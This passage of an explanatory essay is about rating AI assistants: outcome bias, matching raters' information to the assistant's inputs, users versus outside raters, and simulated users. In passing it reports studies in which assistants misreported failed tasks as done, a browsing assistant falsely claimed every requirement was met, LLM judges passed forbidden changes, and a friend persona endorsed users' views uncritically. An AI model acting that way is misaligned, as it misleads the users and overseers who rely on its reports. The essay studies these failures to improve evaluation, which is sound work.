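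Knowing the outcome can distort a rating in two ways. People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, which is called hindsight bias. They also tend to judge a decision more harshly after a bad outcome, even when the probabilities are fixed, as they were in the heart case. This is called outcome bias. *Looking back on the London Olympics*, by Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, describes the two as independent effects. A rater who learns of Dana's phone call might think the assistant should have expected Sam's plans to change. Telling the rater that the chance was only 10% would correct that belief, but the rater might still mark the assistant down.

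Baron and Hershey don't claim that outcomes are always irrelevant to the quality of a decision. If the rater can't see what the decision maker knew, a bad result is evidence of a bad decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of assistants are careful and pick the wrong day 10% of the time, while the careless half do so 40% of the time. After a wrong day, the chance that the assistant was careless rises from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. A rater who has the calendar and the email can assess the decision directly, so learning that the day was wrong adds no further evidence. Outcome information is therefore most useful for judging a decision when the rater lacks matched information, and most likely to do harm when the rater already has that information.

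### Ratings at delivery and after verification

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected simulated users' ratings at both moments. Nine models carried out 74 tasks in a web browser. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra played the users, rewriting each task's instruction in the words of a particular person, such as a retiree. At delivery, the simulated user rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after seeing its final answer and the tabs it had left open. If the task was to change something on a website, the user rated the assistant again after learning what had changed.

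Among failed tasks of this kind, the mean rating fell from 3.55 at delivery to 2.39 after verification. Users believed that 56% of the failed tasks were done at delivery, but only 27% after verification. Verification also made the ratings better at separating success from failure. The chance that a randomly chosen successful task had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one (counting a tie as half) rose from 0.62 to 0.76.

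But Li and colleagues looked at 343 runs in which a model scored worse than it had with the original instruction. In 138 of them, the assistant had stopped because the user had asked it to, for example so that the user could review a draft before anything was sent.

| Why the task counted as failed | Runs | Rating at delivery | Rating after verification | Judged done at delivery | Judged done after verification |
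|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stopped as the user had asked | 138 | 3.69 | 1.86 | 62% | 7% |
| Other failure, with a misleading report | 75 | 3.47 | 2.63 | 55% | 33% |
| Other failure, with an accurate report | 130 | 3.13 | 2.31 | 41% | 24% |

After verification, the assistants that had obeyed the user received the lowest ratings, because the simulated user still had the original instruction to make the final submission and could now see on the website that nothing had been submitted. The assistants had never seen that instruction. Li and colleagues therefore use the rating at delivery to judge how well the assistant served the user, and the later rating only to compare the result with the original goal.

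The other two rows show a weakness of ratings given at delivery. Assistants that misreported a failure received higher ratings than those that reported it accurately, and verification reduced that advantage only slightly. These runs differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the false reports caused the higher ratings.

Simulated ratings are also an uncertain guide to human ones. Two people rated a subset of the same work, and each person's ratings were within one point of the simulated user's in nearly 80% of cases at delivery and about 65% after verification.

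### Facts the assistant could have asked for

Judging an assistant only by what it knew may seem too lenient if we hold it responsible for any fact that a simple question would have uncovered. The assistant could have asked Dana whether Friday was right, and the chatbot advising the 17-year-old could have asked about her health.

The expected-value formula already covers much of this objection, because asking is one of the available actions. The assistant can therefore be at fault for not asking even if it isn't at fault for not knowing the answer. With the numbers from Dana's case, moving the meeting without asking is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), where p is the probability that Friday is right. This exceeds the 6 points for asking only if p is above about 87%. At 90%, the assistant was right not to ask. If Sam's email had been three weeks old and p only 70%, moving the meeting would have been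 worth 1 point, and not asking would have been a bad decision even if Friday had turned out to be right.

To judge whether the assistant should have asked a question, a rater needs to know what it could have asked and how disruptive asking would have been, but should not yet know the answer. As Baron and Hershey point out, the argument that someone should have gathered more information is equally true after a good result, but people are more likely to notice it after a bad one.

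Requiring assistants to always ask a question doesn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask the user at least one question before acting, the share of requirements it met on the rewritten requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. On tasks that involved changing a website and used the original instruction, the share fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated users answered with constraints that weren't in the instruction. The score measures success against the original instruction, so respecting those constraints doesn't raise it. Across the main experiment, only 24% of the assistants' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Someone judging whether an assistant should have asked therefore also has to consider which question it would have asked.

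### Reporting both scores

A single score that combines decisions and results doesn't show developers what to fix. If the assistant decides well but gets poor results, better reasoning about the same inputs won't help much, and developers should look at what the assistant can see or find out. If it gets good results from poor decisions, it was lucky or the test cases were easy, and it will probably do worse elsewhere. As with the coffee question, developers should also report the results separately for each type of user.

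The same rater can provide both scores by first reading only what the assistant had and scoring the decision, then learning the outcome and rating the benefit without changing the first score. Many of Baron and Hershey's students stuck to ratings they remembered giving, which suggests that scoring the decision first helps protect against outcome bias. Using separate raters is safer but costs more. The second score also requires someone to find out what happened. The person who was helped is an obvious source, but not always the best judge of the benefit.

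For Dana's assistant, the report would show 7 points for the decision, the most any of the three actions could earn, and −20 for the result. Training it to ask about every meeting would lose her an average of one point per meeting. Giving it access to her call notes might fix the problem with a smaller loss.

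## How can the rater's view be matched to the assistant's inputs?

A rater can score an assistant's decision only after reading what the assistant read. The researcher therefore lists every input the assistant had, marks which ones the rater will see, and adds any missing input that could change the rater's score. The researcher then checks whether raters understood the material and how much their scores change when part of it is missing.

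For example, *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) publishes templates for both the inputs to an assistant that shares office files and the inputs to the human reviewer. In one case, a finance analyst asks the assistant to send a confidential quarterly report to an outside consultant and claims that management has agreed. Company policy requires an approval that is valid when the report is shared. In a harder variant, there was an approval earlier in the conversation, but it has expired.

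### Listing the inputs

Asif and colleagues build the assistant's context from seven parts: system instructions, the user's objective, the policies that apply, descriptions of the tools, memory records, the conversation so far and the latest tool result. They first strip out secrets and the labels used for grading. For other assistants, the list should also include any retrieved documents, images or worked examples they receive.

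The list should record what reached the model, which may be less than the designers meant to send. In Im's study, the safeguard never received the order status because its digest had cut that part off. The list also changes from turn to turn. By turn 12 the assistant has read tool results it lacked at turn 3, so a rater who sees all twelve turns when judging the choice at turn 3 already knows part of the outcome.

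### Marking what the rater gets

Conversations in *BLINDSPOT* average 14.7 turns, and human reviewers see only the cases that automatic checks couldn't settle. For each case, they get a compact packet instead of the entire record. The table compares this packet with the assistant's inputs, and the last column suggests how to adapt the packet for a rater who has to judge the assistant's decision.

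| Item | Assistant | Reviewer's packet | For judging the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | full text | not included | add, as they are only a few lines |
| User's objective | yes | yes | no change |
| Policies | all that apply | the rule in dispute | add any other rule that could apply |
| Tools | technical descriptions | not included | translate into a plain list of possible actions |
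| Memory | selected records | not included | add the same records |
| Conversation | all turns so far | the disputed turns | add every earlier turn about the approval |
| Tool results | as returned | those in the disputed turns | add earlier results about the approval |
| Files before and after | only what the tools returned | relevant state and changes | show after the rater has scored the decision |
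| Verdicts of a rule-based check and two LLM judges | no | yes | leave out, or show after scoring |

The missing rows matter most when the approval has expired. If the packet starts at the request to share, the assistant appears to have trusted a claim with no evidence behind it. With the earlier turns, the reviewer can see that the approval was once real and that the assistant failed to check its date. The list of tools also matters because it shows the reviewer that the assistant had a tool for checking approvals.

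Asif and colleagues include the state of the files because they want to label the outcome, and an assistant's statement that it shared a report doesn't prove that it did. A rater scoring the assistant's decision should see that evidence later. The LLM judges' verdicts are riskier to show, because a reviewer who reads them first may simply side with one.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) dealt with a similar risk by controlling when raters saw AI-written material. Raters compared two messages that an assistant might send and marked whether each leaked something private or left out something needed. Only after committing to an answer did they see an AI-written comparison of the facts in each message, which contained no verdict, and they could then revise their answer.

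In the same study, raters read a short story about the situation and the user's instruction, but not the tool results or memories the assistant had drawn on. They could often recognise a leak from the message itself, but to spot an omission they mostly had to compare the two messages, so they would probably miss a fact absent from both. Pairs of raters agreed about omissions 75.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to the low base rate, as raters marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting something. At that rate, random marking would produce 72.4% agreement, so individual raters agreed little more often than chance. Majority labels were more reliable than this suggests when Tamber and colleagues compared them with their own reference labels.

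Raters can also receive information the assistant never had. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of assistants that pursue a goal without noticing that it is unsafe or impossible, the rating screen showed every step with its reasoning and screenshots. It also included an explanation of the task, with cues about the fault to look for. Such cues help if the aim is to find every instance of the fault, but the scores can't show how often someone without the cues would notice it.

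### Adding, restricting and translating

Showing raters more of what the assistant saw is the obvious way to close a gap, but it takes more time. The failed searches in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. In *Counsel* (2026), checking the errors that an LLM judge had flagged took about 20 minutes per customer-service conversation and 30 minutes per coding task. At 20 minutes each, having three people rate 1,000 conversations would take 1,000 hours.

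Raters who see the complete record can still disagree. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science read full histories of failed runs to find the step where each run first went wrong. Two readers of the same run chose exactly the same step 40.3% of the time, and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Some failures may have no single starting point, but a score that depends on finding one will still vary with the reader.

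The alternative is to restrict the assistant to what raters can reasonably take in, as in the gem puzzles, which froze its beliefs. The test then measures a weaker assistant than the one people use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, recommends evaluating a system together with its built-in tools, because a test of the bare model wouldn't represent how the system performs in use. Evaluators who run a restricted test therefore need to run an unrestricted one as well.

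Translation keeps the content and changes the form, for instance by turning a tool's raw output into a screenshot, but someone has to decide which details to keep. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant says in its summary that it found a product meeting every requirement, although it had failed to apply the right filters and missed another product that qualified. A rater who sees this summary instead of the log has no reason to doubt it.

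### Showing the sources behind an answer

When an assistant searches the web, the most useful thing to add to the rater's view is often the source. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT collected quotations while it browsed, and raters judged its accuracy by whether the quotations supported its claims. In the same year, Google researchers proposed attribution ratings, in which raters judge whether a statement holds "according to" a given source. Both methods spare raters from repeating the research. But a source can be wrong, and if the assistant picks the quotations, the rater may never see a page that contradicts its answer.

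Today's assistants also click, sort and filter, so a link may not reproduce what they saw. If an assistant sorted apartments by price and limited them to one city, a rater who follows the link may get the unsorted national list. Zhang and colleagues built a tool, also called HANSEL, that reopens the important pages with the search terms, filters and scroll position in place and highlights the evidence. Two researchers spent about 20 hours going through 96 browsing tasks to see how much of a record a checker needs. The average task had 12 steps, and only three of them helped to verify the answer.

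Fourteen people then each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong, and corrected them where necessary. They used HANSEL for four answers and the full log with ordinary source links for the other four.

| | Log and links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time, when the final answer was correct | 168 s | 130 s |
| Final answers that were correct | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| The same, when the assistant had been wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
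| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The savings in time and the rise in confidence were statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not. With 14 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, the extra confidence isn't a reliable sign of better ratings, because some participants mainly checked that the assistant had taken the expected steps and accepted the answer without examining whether those steps were correct.

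The language model that selects the evidence pages found 86.3% of the pages the researchers had marked, and a rater can't tell from the selection when one is missing. A rater can learn something from an empty selection, though. When asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, one assistant answered from what it called domain knowledge, and a rater would see that from the lack of evidence pages.

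Reviewers of long records usually need such help, and the kind of help matters. For *SearchAuditor*, Claude Opus 4.6 read each failed search together with the correct answer and proposed where the error lay and what type it was. Annotators had to check every proposal and could discard it. But only one person labelled each case, so readers can't tell from the labels how often another annotator, or the same one without the proposals, would have chosen differently. The students in *LongRCA Bench* got machine-written summaries that described what had happened at each stage but didn't suggest a cause. Neutral summaries like these, with the full record one click away, seem the better compromise. They can still leave out the decisive step, so some raters should read a random sample of records in full.

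### Testing comprehension

A well-chosen packet helps only if the rater understands it. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested understanding directly, with 14 or 15 questions about each record. Its eight participants needed 90 seconds per question with a purpose-built display and 145 seconds with an existing one. Even at the faster rate, the full set takes more than 20 minutes per record, so it is better suited to choosing a display than to routine rating. In an evaluation with hundreds of cases, there is time for only a few questions per case, about the facts that decide the verdict. For the shared report, raters might be asked whether the approval was still valid when the assistant acted and whether the assistant could have checked it.

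If many raters get the same question wrong, the researcher should rewrite the material. Excluding those raters would leave a sample of unusually patient or expert people. Tamber and colleagues ran three pilots with five people each, then simplified the instructions and reduced the number of cases per session.

Raters may also understand every fact and still disagree because they are answering different questions. Ying and colleagues distinguish truly ambiguous cases from tasks whose wording people read differently. If half the raters think they are judging the assistant's decision and half think they are judging the result, their scores will split over the expired approval, and more background won't resolve the split. Asking raters to state in a sentence what they are judging would reveal this.

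### Measuring how much the information matters

A researcher can rarely match everything, so it helps to know which gaps move the scores. For a subset of conversations, one randomly chosen group of raters sees the full packet and another sees it without item j. For conversation i, the shift is

d_ij = (mean score with j) − (mean score without j).

The average shift shows whether the item makes raters more lenient or harsher overall, but large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. If the tool results raise 20 scores by two points and lower 20 others by two, the average shift is zero, although every score has changed. The average size of the shift, ignoring its sign, would be two points.

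That second figure needs a baseline, because two groups with identical packets would also differ a little. Suppose scores for the same conversation have a standard deviation of one point and each group has three raters. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the difference between the two group means has a standard deviation of √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.82, and its average size is about 0.65 points. An average shift of 0.7 points would therefore be close to what chance alone produces, while a shift of two points would be well above it. A control in which both groups get the same packet would measure the baseline without these assumptions.

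Seven items can be combined into 128 possible packets. Removing one item at a time needs only eight conditions, including the full packet, but it misses items that can replace each other. If both a memory record and a tool result show that the approval expired, removing only one of them changes nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. The researcher has to remove such items together. The evaluation report should give the changes in ratings and say whether any of them changed which assistant ranked first.

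### The same files, but different information

Two parties can receive the same files and still take in different information. In the file-sharing case, a compliance officer knows that approvals expire and looks for the date, while a student may not. A rater may also be tired by the tenth case. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study, whose first language wasn't English, said that pages of unhighlighted text took longer to understand or translate. Whether the information comes as pictures or symbols also matters. GPT-4V misread pictures of mazes that people took in at a glance, while CLIPS received the mazes as exact coordinates.

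Models also have background knowledge. A model's training data may include a well-known psychological test and its answers, so Burnell and colleagues recommend private test questions. A model also may not use the text it is given, as when the LLM judges passed forbidden changes.

People also get information from the setting in which they read a file. Participants in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) judged emails one at a time in an online task. An employee would see the same message among other mail in an inbox, during a working day, and might know whether the sender had any reason to write.

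Giving people and models the same practice can matter more than giving them the same files. In a 2024 study, Andrew Lampinen examined how language models handle sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, such as "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are here". Earlier work had found that models handled such sentences less reliably than people, but this was partly because the people had received instructions and training and the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with worked examples, which contained much less material than the human training, they did better than the people had. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

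That doesn't settle how much practice is fair. A person needs a few examples to understand what the experimenter wants. A model may need them too, but it can also pick up an answer pattern from them. The safest course is to test both people and models with and without examples and publish all four results.

### Recommendations for human baselines

A human baseline is how well people perform on the same problems as the AI system. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving the people and the system the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and access to tools. They also want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and they compare the system with the whole range of human scores by calculating the percentage of people it outperforms.

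Their rule about tools is hard to apply when a system's tools are built in. Giving human participants a browser makes the test fairer, but Burnell and colleagues note that psychologists usually restrict tools to keep the test controlled. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers disclose the differences that remain and report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible.

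According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 review of existing baselines by Wei and colleagues found small or convenient samples, people and models tested on different questions, and results without any measure of uncertainty. The mismatch in questions is the most damaging problem for a matched comparison. If the people got easier questions than the models, giving both the same instructions doesn't make their scores comparable.

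Ying and colleagues compared people's answers with the official labels on nine benchmarks and found that they agreed 69.7% of the time on average. For judging whether a remark was supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so a model that answered just as people do would fail that test. They recommend collecting human answers first and comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's, using similar numbers of each. This advice applies when testing whether a model resembles people, not whether it is correct.

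Identical conditions may not be equally natural for people and models, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. Models routinely read tool results as raw code, which most people find tedious. Researchers may have to show people a different format to give them the same opportunity, and should then test whether the new format changes their answers.

### Mail and files that raters may not read

The procedure is hard to apply when the missing row is somebody's mailbox. Even if Dana agreed to let raters read hers, Sam hasn't agreed to let them read his email. Few people do agree. When Yahoo researchers needed labelled messages for *Classifying Emails into Human vs Machine Category* (2021), very few users let anyone examine their mail, and only a limited number of editors were involved. People who let strangers read their mail may also keep different things in their mailboxes than people who don't.

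*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how its researchers handled donated files. They interviewed more than 100 people about their computer use, then selected contributors, who could withdraw their data at any time. The researchers replaced names, addresses and account details with consistent pseudonyms but kept folder structures and the order of events. Contributors inspected and approved the processed files before annotation began. The assistants under test also work from these files. If only the rater's copy were redacted, the assistant would see details that the rater could not.

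Substitutes for private files lack some of what makes the real ones hard. Because client contracts and financial statements are confidential, Yang and colleagues found few of them on personal computers and added rewritten public ones. Some of the test question writers came from the groups that had donated the files and knew the routines behind them. This made the questions realistic, but it also gave the writers knowledge that an assistant could get only from the files.

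Synthetic mailboxes avoid the need for donors. *EmailBench* (2026) uses invented messages on themes from the mail of Enron, the US energy company whose internal correspondence became public after its collapse. It contains none of the original text but keeps names and addresses associated with real people, and its documentation warns against treating synthetic data as anonymous. Invented mail can also be unrepresentative. The three language models that wrote the scenarios for *PrivacyAlign* kept producing medical ones until the researchers capped the share of each subject. *NEST-Phish* cautions that generated emails may have stylistic patterns that real ones lack, and an assistant or a rater could learn to rely on these patterns.

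A synthetic or merged mailbox also has no real owner. Yang and colleagues combined the donated files to create three fictional people, and one task asks the assistant to plan a good afternoon for October 27, 2025. A rater can check the plan against the calendar and past habits, but there is no real person to ask whether the afternoon would have suited them.

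## Can an outside rater speak for the person being helped?

Suppose Dana asks the assistant three times to explain a clause in her lease. A rater who has the lease and every message can check whether the explanation is right. But the rater doesn't know that Dana is asking because she wants to know whether she can sublet her flat for the summer, that she likes short answers, or that she has read enough leases to skip the definitions. Having to repeat herself may also have annoyed her more than the rater can tell from the transcript.

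To judge whether Dana got what she needed, the rater has to guess her unstated aim, her tastes, what she already knew and what the exchange was like for her. Giving the rater the same information the assistant had wouldn't help, because the assistant didn't know these things either.

### Labellers who infer other people's intent

Developers have relied on such guesses since the early days of RLHF for assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models, but about 40 contractors ranked the replies. They had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted and skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could have misread the users' intentions.

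Skipping unclear prompts meant the contractors made fewer wild guesses, but it also removed cases in which the prompt writer's own view would have mattered most. The contractors also initially judged whether replies were potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the replies.

The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, whose choices were not used in training, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. So the training captured preferences that other labellers shared. But none of these figures measures how often labellers agreed with the customers who wrote the prompts.

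Outside raters still stand in for users in research on personalization. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), models built profiles of real users from their past conversations and then wrote replies to suit them. Most of the users came from a public collection that identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, and hired annotators judged the results. In one case, a model concluded from a single translation request that a user was learning French. An annotator can see that one request is weak evidence, but only the user knows whether the conclusion is true. The annotators found the personalized replies no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges mostly preferred the personalized versions, and the users themselves might have agreed with either.

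### The same conversations, rated by users and by readers

To find out how closely outsiders' ratings match those of users, researchers need both for the same conversations. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) used 1,920 conversations with four chatbots designed for social conversation. Each user acted out an assigned emotion and situation, then rated the chatbot's politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and sense, and gave the conversation an overall score. Three crowd workers then read each transcript and answered the same questions.

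Users and readers both found clear differences between the chatbots. The users' ratings also depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy, and so did the differences they found between chatbots. The readers' ratings showed neither effect. Svikhnushina and Pu don't report how closely users and readers agreed on each quality, but the readers barely agreed with each other on any of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall score.

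The readers' scores correlated with the users' at only 0.32 for individual conversations, but at 0.97 when averaged by chatbot. The chatbots' rank orders correlated at 0.61, which was not statistically significant. An ordinary correlation can be higher than a rank correlation when both groups score one system far from the rest, because that system dominates the calculation. Consistent with this, only one chatbot differed significantly from the others in the readers' scores. Outside readers may therefore be good enough to spot a clear winner or loser, but not to choose between close rivals or to tell whether a particular user was satisfied.

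Some of the mismatch is noise. If a single reader's reliability is 0.11, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a three-reader average a reliability of 3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11) = 0.27. If the 0.32 is based on such averages, the average of an unlimited number of readers would have a correlation of about 0.32 / √0.27 = 0.62 with the users. This is a rough estimate, because alpha also penalises readers for being consistently strict or lenient. Still, it suggests that more readers would narrow the gap considerably but not close it.

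Facts missing from the transcript explain at most part of the gap. GPT-4, given the same conversations and detailed instructions, reached 0.58, so the text contained clues that the crowd workers had missed. But the users were acting out somebody else's situation. People with a real problem would have more on their minds that never reached the transcript, and outsiders might do worse at rating their conversations.

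Users aren't perfectly consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose which of two replies they would rather receive, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same reply 73.9% of the time when they had called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. An outside rater can't be expected to predict a slight preference that the person may not hold three days later.

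### Raters with a similar background or the same expertise

One possible remedy is to choose outsiders who resemble the user. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27. Six outsiders labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these. Averaged over the emotions, the similar outsiders found 29% of the cases the writers had marked, and the others found 24%. The difference was statistically significant, but even the similar outsiders missed most of what the writers reported. Someone judging a user's satisfaction from text has to make the same kind of inference, although these posts weren't conversations with an assistant.

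Shared expertise doesn't fully replace first-hand knowledge. For *Roleplay-doh* (2024), Louie, Nandi and colleagues had 25 counsellors create simulated patients for training novices, each modelled on a difficult case from the counsellor's own past. Each counsellor compared a patient based only on a written description with one that also followed rules the counsellor had added. The creators rated the second version 0.80 points higher for authenticity on a seven-point scale, while five other equally qualified counsellors who read the transcripts rated it only 0.31 points higher.

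The creators knew which version contained their rules, so pride may explain part of their enthusiasm. The researchers also asked them how closely the patient resembled the person they remembered. The other counsellors had never met that person, so the researchers asked them how closely the patient resembled a typical case instead.

### Judging for a persona

If researchers can't reach the user, they can describe one and ask raters to judge on that person's behalf. *From Feelings to Metrics* used this method to study "vibe-testing", the informal practice of trying models on one's own kind of work and judging the replies by one's own standards. Six graduate students judged coding answers on behalf of either a novice or an advanced developer. Some of the answers were to standard benchmark questions and others were to versions rewritten for the persona.

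On the standard questions, pairs of annotators chose the same answer 94.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. On the personalized ones, agreement fell to 40.0% and kappa to −0.17, which means less agreement than expected by chance.

The second result is based on very little data. The researchers count eight personalized items among the 32 in the study, although the totals in their results imply ten. The 40.0% is an average over 15 pairs of annotators, who shared 24 judgments, or fewer than two per pair. All six annotators judged two of the items, and 15 of the 24 shared judgments probably came from one of those two. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

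The drop in agreement also can't be attributed to the persona alone. The annotators were judging for somebody else in both conditions, and they agreed very well on the standard questions. The personalized prompts added requirements and often drew longer answers. In interviews, annotators said they sometimes skimmed the longer answers and fell back on rules of thumb. They also struggled to judge whether answers met technical preferences that they didn't share or fully understand, such as a particular kind of algorithmic explanation. No developers with those preferences took part, though they would at least have known what to look for.

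### What untrained readers miss

The person who was helped can still misjudge some of the help. A user may be pleased with legal advice that is wrong, and a pleasant tone can make weak advice harder to recognise. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of problem in emotional support. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

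The researchers measured three kinds of behaviour: soothing (comforting the writer), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the writer's account of why something happened or who was to blame). The table shows how far each role shifted these behaviours from the default, in standard deviations, as judged by two LLMs. The last column shows how helpful lay readers found a smaller set of 90 replies, on a scale from 0 to 4.

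| Role | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 | 2.87 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 | 2.78 |

The friend was more likely than the therapist to confirm the writer's view and less likely to question it, but lay readers found the two about equally helpful. These readers also had trouble spotting endorsement when the researchers asked them to look for it. Two clinically trained annotators independently coded 60 of the replies. Where both marked a form of endorsement as present, the majority of lay readers noticed it in 18 of 30 cases (60%). Where both marked it as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

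These lay readers were 94 American adults recruited online, not users, despite the paper's title. Each read a stranger's post and three replies to it. The study therefore shows that untrained outsiders miss things that trained outsiders notice, but not what the person who wrote the post would have noticed. That person might be less alert to endorsement, since agreement with one's own view can seem like good sense. Or they might know that their boss had treated them unfairly, in which case the endorsement was correct.

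The trained annotators didn't have that knowledge either, and they found endorsement hard to judge, with a kappa of only 0.40 compared with 0.80 for soothing. The 30 cases were the ones both annotators agreed on, so they were probably among the clearer ones, but the lay readers still missed 12. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, and they didn't measure whether it harmed anyone. Their results support using trained raters to detect a behaviour, but not treating every detected case as a mistake.

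### Choosing a rater for each question

The evidence favours different raters for different questions.

| Question | Suitable rater | What this rater may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Was the person satisfied, and did the help fit their aim and tastes? | the person who was helped | whether the advice was sound |
| Was the help factually or professionally sound? | a trained rater with the record and the sources | what the person really wanted |
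| Did the person benefit in the long run? | the person or someone following the case, once the outcome is known | whether the assistant could have foreseen the outcome |

Untrained outside readers don't appear in the table, but they are cheap and can be useful for rough comparisons if researchers average several readers' ratings. In the study of film recommendations by Müller and colleagues, a single reader's rating of the seeker's satisfaction had a reliability of 0.30, and averaging about five readers' ratings raised it to 0.69. For ratings of how human the recommender seemed, averaging raised reliability only from 0.12 to 0.41. These figures measure how consistently readers would rank the conversations, not whether the film seekers would have agreed with them.

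An outside rater may judge better when told more about the person's aim. In the browser tasks of Li and colleagues, a simulated user given the full need separated successful from failed work better than an automated judge outside the conversation. A study with real people can collect some of this information by asking each user, right after they rate the reply, to write a sentence or two about what they were trying to achieve. A professional can then score the reply twice, before and after reading the user's note. In Dana's case, the first score might be high because the reply explains the clause accurately, and the second lower because it never mentions subletting. The difference shows how much her unstated aim mattered, and developers can consider whether the assistant should have asked about it.

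### Keeping the ratings apart

Averaging a study's different kinds of rating into one number loses the differences they were collected to show. Suppose a user gives one reply 5 points and a professional gives it 2, while both give another reply 3.5. Each reply averages 3.5, even though the first is well liked and possibly dangerous and the second is mediocre.

Reporting a separate total for each group is better, but still not enough. Suppose users were satisfied with 80 of 100 replies and professionals found 75 of the 100 sound. The number of replies that satisfied the user but were unsound could then be anything from 5 to 25. To find it, the study has to keep both ratings attached to the same conversation:

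| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfied | 60 | 20 |
| User dissatisfied | 15 | 5 |

In this invented example, training on user ratings would encourage the 20 unsound replies that satisfied users. The 15 sound replies that left users dissatisfied need a different fix, perhaps a clearer explanation or a question about what the user wanted.

Professionals need to rate only a random sample of conversations to estimate the four shares. Researchers can add cases from topics where mistakes could do serious harm, as long as they report those separately. Asking users and professionals at least one identical question also makes their answers directly comparable. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, for example, users rated all 314 of their conversations and outsiders answered the same questions about a subset.

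Chi and colleagues recommend a similar division for emotional support, with users rating their experience, clinically informed raters checking for specific behaviours, and LLM judges monitoring those behaviours at a larger scale. If the developer still has to choose one version of an assistant to release, it can fix a rule in advance, such as rejecting any version whose advice is unsound more than 5% of the time and then picking the one users like best. Someone still has to choose the 5% limit, but others can see it and object to it, whereas averaging the ratings would hide the same decision in the weights.

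## How is a simulated user built, and what should it know?

An outside rater usually reads an exchange between an assistant and a real user, but in many evaluations the user is also a program, so nobody had the problem that the assistant was meant to solve. Balog and Zhai define user simulation as producing a user's next action from four things: the task, the system, facts about the user, and the interaction so far. They point out that older tests of search engines already contain a crude simulated user. Such tests assume, for example, a user who recognises every relevant document in a list of results. An explicit simulator at least lets other people see and dispute the assumptions.

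Developers use simulated users both to test finished assistants and to train new ones. If a simulated user is unrealistic, a test gives the assistant the wrong score. In training, the assistant adapts to the unrealistic behavior, and real people then have to use that assistant.

### A planner that makes mistakes

One way to build a simulated user is to treat people as planners who usually choose well. The designers supply a goal and a value V(a) for each available action a, and the program picks an action with probability

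P(a) = e^(βV(a)) / Σ e^(βV(a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. This is the rule by which CLIPS, the assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, interpreted a player's moves, with values in place of costs. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the program almost always takes the best one. With two actions and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

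Suppose Dana wants her meeting on Monday and the assistant proposes Friday. (The values are invented.)

| Simulated Dana's action | Value | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the day | 6 | 72% | 44% |
| Repeat the request | 5 | 27% | 36% |
| Accept Friday | 2 | 1% | 20% |

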